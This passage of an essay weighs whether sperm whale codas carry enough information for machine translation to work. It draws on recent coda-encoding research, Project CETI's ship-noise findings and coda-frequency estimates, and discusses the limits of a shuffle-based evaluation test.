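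Pilcher's view that researchers are on the cusp of meaningful conversation with animals seems premature, at least for sperm whales. In *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (October 2026), working out what codas encode is still a goal. The paper trains a model on two aspects of a coda, the timing of the clicks and the frequencies within each click, some of which resemble vowels. One question is which features reveal the caller. According to the paper, the common 1+1+3 pattern does not reliably distinguish whales in the same family. ShufflEval needs a conversation divided into turns, so researchers would have to identify the callers in another way or divide the recording by time.

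Project CETI also reported in July that sperm whales change their codas near ships (National Geographic, *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, 2026). Several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the gaps between clicks and used one pattern more than another (Bassi, *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, 2026). The whales might be saying something about the ship, or they might be making themselves heard, as people do in a noisy room. A translator that turned shorter gaps into "The ship is closer" would produce a well-ordered story as a ship approached, so it would pass the shuffle test even if the whales were only making themselves heard.

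Nobody knows yet whether codas are complex enough for these methods. Maier (2026), in *Listening to the Deep*, reports about 22 types of coda, with the two most common making up roughly two thirds of those recorded. At those proportions, the type of a coda can convey at most about 3 bits, as much as a choice among eight equally likely words. The vowel-like frequencies and small changes in timing may add a good deal more. If they don't, whale conversations could be more like the cows' than like the calf's with its mother, and even the mermaid might score close to 0.5.
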